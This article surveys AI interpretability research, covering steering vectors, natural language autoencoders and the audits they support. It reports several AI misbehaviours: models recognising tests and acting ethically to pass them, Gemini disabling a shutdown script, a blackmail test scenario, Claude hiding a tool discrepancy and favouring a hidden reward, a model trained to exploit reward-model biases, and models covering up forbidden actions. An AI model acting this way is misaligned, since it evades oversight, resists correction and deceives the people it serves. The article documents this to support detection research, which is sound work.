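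The agreement between OpenAI and Goodfire is another partial remedy. It will let outsiders examine the internals of models that the public can't download, and one of the laboratories' main critics on the question of neurons works at Goodfire. Readers will still have to trust what the assessors choose and are allowed to publish.

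## Is complete reverse engineering still the goal?

Complete reverse engineering is no longer the main priority at Anthropic. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, first author of the 2025 study that traced computations through Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced that the company's interpretability team had changed its focus substantially over the past year (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts produce a model's behaviour. It now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

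### From curiosity to a brain scan

Full understanding wasn't the original aim either. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues began by observing that people understood "surprisingly little of why certain models work and others don't". They used their pictures to check what a network had learned, and hoped the pictures would also help engineers improve network designs. They wondered whether artists might use the technique too, but did not mention dangerous AI.

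The argument for completeness came later and was largely about safety, as when Elhage and colleagues argued for a complete list of features. Researchers with a partial list might find a sign that a model intends to deceive its user, but to show that it has no such intention, they would have to account for every part of the model that could hold one.

In April 2025, Amodei compared the goal to an MRI scan. A developer would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses in its safeguards, treat the problems with further training, and scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

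Amodei's forecast was more cautious. Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035), but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. The scan might arrive years too late. Amodei gave this as one reason to restrict chip exports to China, arguing that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

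Such a scan would not require complete reverse engineering. A radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how every cell works. But Amodei did not clearly separate the two goals, since he also wrote of a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Anthropic was a long way from that. Its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million working features, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

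### Is full understanding possible?

By 2025, Nanda of Google DeepMind no longer thought complete reverse engineering was the goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summed up his message as saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda argued that models are too complex and messy for anyone to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees about their behaviour.

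Nanda preferred a portfolio of imperfect methods, including linear probes, the simple detectors that had beaten sparse autoencoders in the DeepMind team's own test. A portfolio works best when its methods fail in different cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of deceptive answers. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only 4% of the answers, but if they miss the same answers, the second detector adds nothing. Nanda hoped such methods could make people fairly confident that one generation of AI wasn't sabotaging them, and that this might help with the next generation, but wasn't sure it would.

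*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) draws a warning for interpretability from brain scans. In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 regions has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false positive, about ten will seem to respond by chance.

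Méloux and colleagues see similar errors in AI interpretability, where several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. Researchers should also check whether their data could distinguish those alternatives. If two computations would produce the same observations, more data of the same kind won't show which one the network uses. This criticism applies to practical tools as well as to complete reverse engineering, because a false explanation can mislead an auditor.

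### Google DeepMind's change of course

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team would instead work on practical problems that people need to solve before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) arrives.

The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. The errors in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. The behaviour that matters most for safety now involves large models that use tools and write long chains of reasoning, and most existing techniques work poorly on it.

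The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, a direction that represents being in a test. They then subtracted it while the model was working:

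$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{control}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but the rate outside tests isn't necessarily 8%. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, and several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out side effects a core difficulty of this kind of research.

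To avoid fooling itself, the DeepMind team now uses proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a problem with future ones. For example, researchers who want to detect hidden goals in future AI might try to find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. The team also tries simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't have to examine its activations.

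*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to keeping the field's tools while judging them by whether they improve a chosen measure. People who did pure research hoped that understanding would be useful in ways they couldn't specify in advance, so a measure chosen now might miss the benefit.

The group's history gives this objection some weight. The Clarity team's work on curve detectors took months, whereas the DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. But Nanda and colleagues accept any substantial, falsifiable prediction as a test of understanding, and Clarity's hand-written curve detectors would probably have qualified. They also call complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and don't want everyone to stop pursuing it. They claim that an additional researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on practical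 tasks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were working on this kind of interpretability, a small part of a field that Wiblin put at hundreds.

Lindsey's team worked more freely. Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that objective tasks were useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The team began the Sonnet 4.5 experiment out of curiosity about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda and colleagues attribute the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models and private training records, where even unplanned exploration is likely to find something.

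### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

A year later, Lindsey argued that safety work needed interpretability immediately, partly because monitorability was likely to decline. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which becomes less reliable if models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

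Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These results make the DeepMind team's advice to start with written reasoning less useful for newer models. Gemini had written down its conflicting instructions, so the researchers could see that it was confused. If a model doesn't write down such details, they may have to look at its activations.

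The other reason was that AI systems had misbehaved outside simulations. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. *Anthropic's Alignment* page also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was thinking and what led it to act as it did, and Lindsey's team has put considerable work into answering these questions.

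Both reasons count against waiting for complete reverse engineering, though neither shows that it is impossible. The team now works on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes to new situations. Anthropic lists studies of how models represent emotions and of a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output.

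The workspace study introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that show how much small changes at one point in a model would affect another point. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, but noisy slopes at some positions spoil the average. So an improved version that Anthropic described in October 2026 groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. The lens is more useful for finding a concept that a model used in its reasoning than for explaining how the model's parts computed it.

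### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a short text of ordinary sentences, then rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A sparse autoencoder instead rebuilds an activation from learned features.

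The method uses two language models. The verbalizer $V$ receives a single activation $h$ from the residual stream of the model under study and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2, \qquad \hat h = R(z), \quad z \sim V(h)$$

If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

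Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's usual numbers with the activation. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in this form. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

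After this preparation, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to good reconstructions more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to recover activations from the new descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its initial way of writing.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

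$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing $\bar h$ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Initial training usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

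The reconstruction error does not measure whether a description is true or readable. The two models could therefore develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the text that the model under study was reading. In some early runs without the preparation stage, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished autoencoders for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer sometimes quoted sentences from the original text, but its descriptions, at fewer than 500 tokens, were too short to copy the whole text.

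### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where Claude answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations with different languages, the descriptions consistently mentioned the language Claude would later use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

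The researchers suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because they suggested a cause that the researchers could check without the autoencoder.

In another case, researchers asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, but rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and they referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. An attribution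 graph confirmed that Claude had calculated its own answer early and gave it more weight than the tool's, but the graph doesn't show what Claude intended.

Researchers can also use the descriptions to change Claude's behaviour. For the rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. Claude then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Because the edit contained the word "mouse", it may have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

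A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions before the conversation) said that even numbers earned a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit changed what Claude seemed to believe about the reward without naming an odd number. But Claude's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup, and it didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

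### Does Claude know when it is in a test?

One safety test checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run it didn't, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

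To measure how common such suspicions were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Claude's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one description clearly referred to a test. An AI grader judged this, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, Claude showed awareness in two of 50 ordinary programming conversations, or 4%, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in its written responses.

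Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when that belief should have changed. When they steered Claude towards or away from the idea of a test, the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. They also made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a request from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

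These results support using the measure to compare tests. But the percentages don't show how strongly Claude believes it is in a test, and they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, sampling 50 per response would flag about 5% of responses even if Claude suspected nothing.

The method can also miss suspicions that Claude states openly. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed awareness less often than Claude's own writing did. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens next to Claude's written suspicions left them out. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that Claude has no suspicion.

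### Can the method find a hidden motive?

Fraser-Taliente's team also tested the method on the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models. Its training used invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them.

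The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and, depending on the experiment, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models, not just notice that it put chocolate in recipes.

With the natural language autoencoder, auditors could find this motive even without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. A typical successful auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that labelled the addition as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases but not for the general idea, and it didn't reliably help.

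The advantage depended on what else the auditor had. Auditors that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented Oxford documents, often found those documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further benefit. Auditors with data from all the stages did worse, apparently because they assumed that the problem came from later training and searched there. The autoencoder did help these auditors. It didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that auditors found.

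The test was easier than a real audit in one important respect. The researchers took activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer included references to particular biases but not to reward models. An auditor who didn't already know about the motive might have chosen the later layer and missed it.

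The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents even though they weren't in its own training data. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, so this isn't an unfair advantage. But the hidden information was available in both the verbalizer's weights and the activation, which makes it harder to tell which of them a description came from.

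### Plausible but false explanations

The verbalizer often produces false statements. When the model was processing a text about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. False statements were usually related to the text, which makes them harder to notice. More training improved the reconstructions but did not noticeably reduce the rate of false statements.

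The researchers suggest looking for claims that appear in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, since these are more likely to be true. They also tried removing individual claims and checking how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether a single claim was true.

This evidence all concerns statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Statements about what Claude believes or intends matter more in an audit and are much harder to verify. A verbalizer that is right about the subject of a passage might still be wrong about Claude's motives. It is a language model, so it can also add a plausible inference that wasn't in the activation. Simpler tools such as linear probes are less able to invent information this way.

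Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that the verbalizer could be honest about a deceptive model, because it is rewarded for describing activations, not for answering an auditor's questions. But it may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a hidden backdoor that makes it misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger might not be able to describe the trigger, even if other interpretability methods could find it.

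The method is also limited by the compute it needs. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so the verbalizer would have to write about 5 million tokens to describe every token in a 10,000-token conversation. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer conversations, which are common in audits.

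A description also doesn't show which part of an activation led to the description, how the model combined information across layers, or what algorithm it used. Reverse engineering was meant to answer those questions, and some still matter in practical work. With the faulty code tool, the descriptions suggested that Claude had relied on its own answer, but the researchers used an attribution graph to check how that answer had competed with the tool's.
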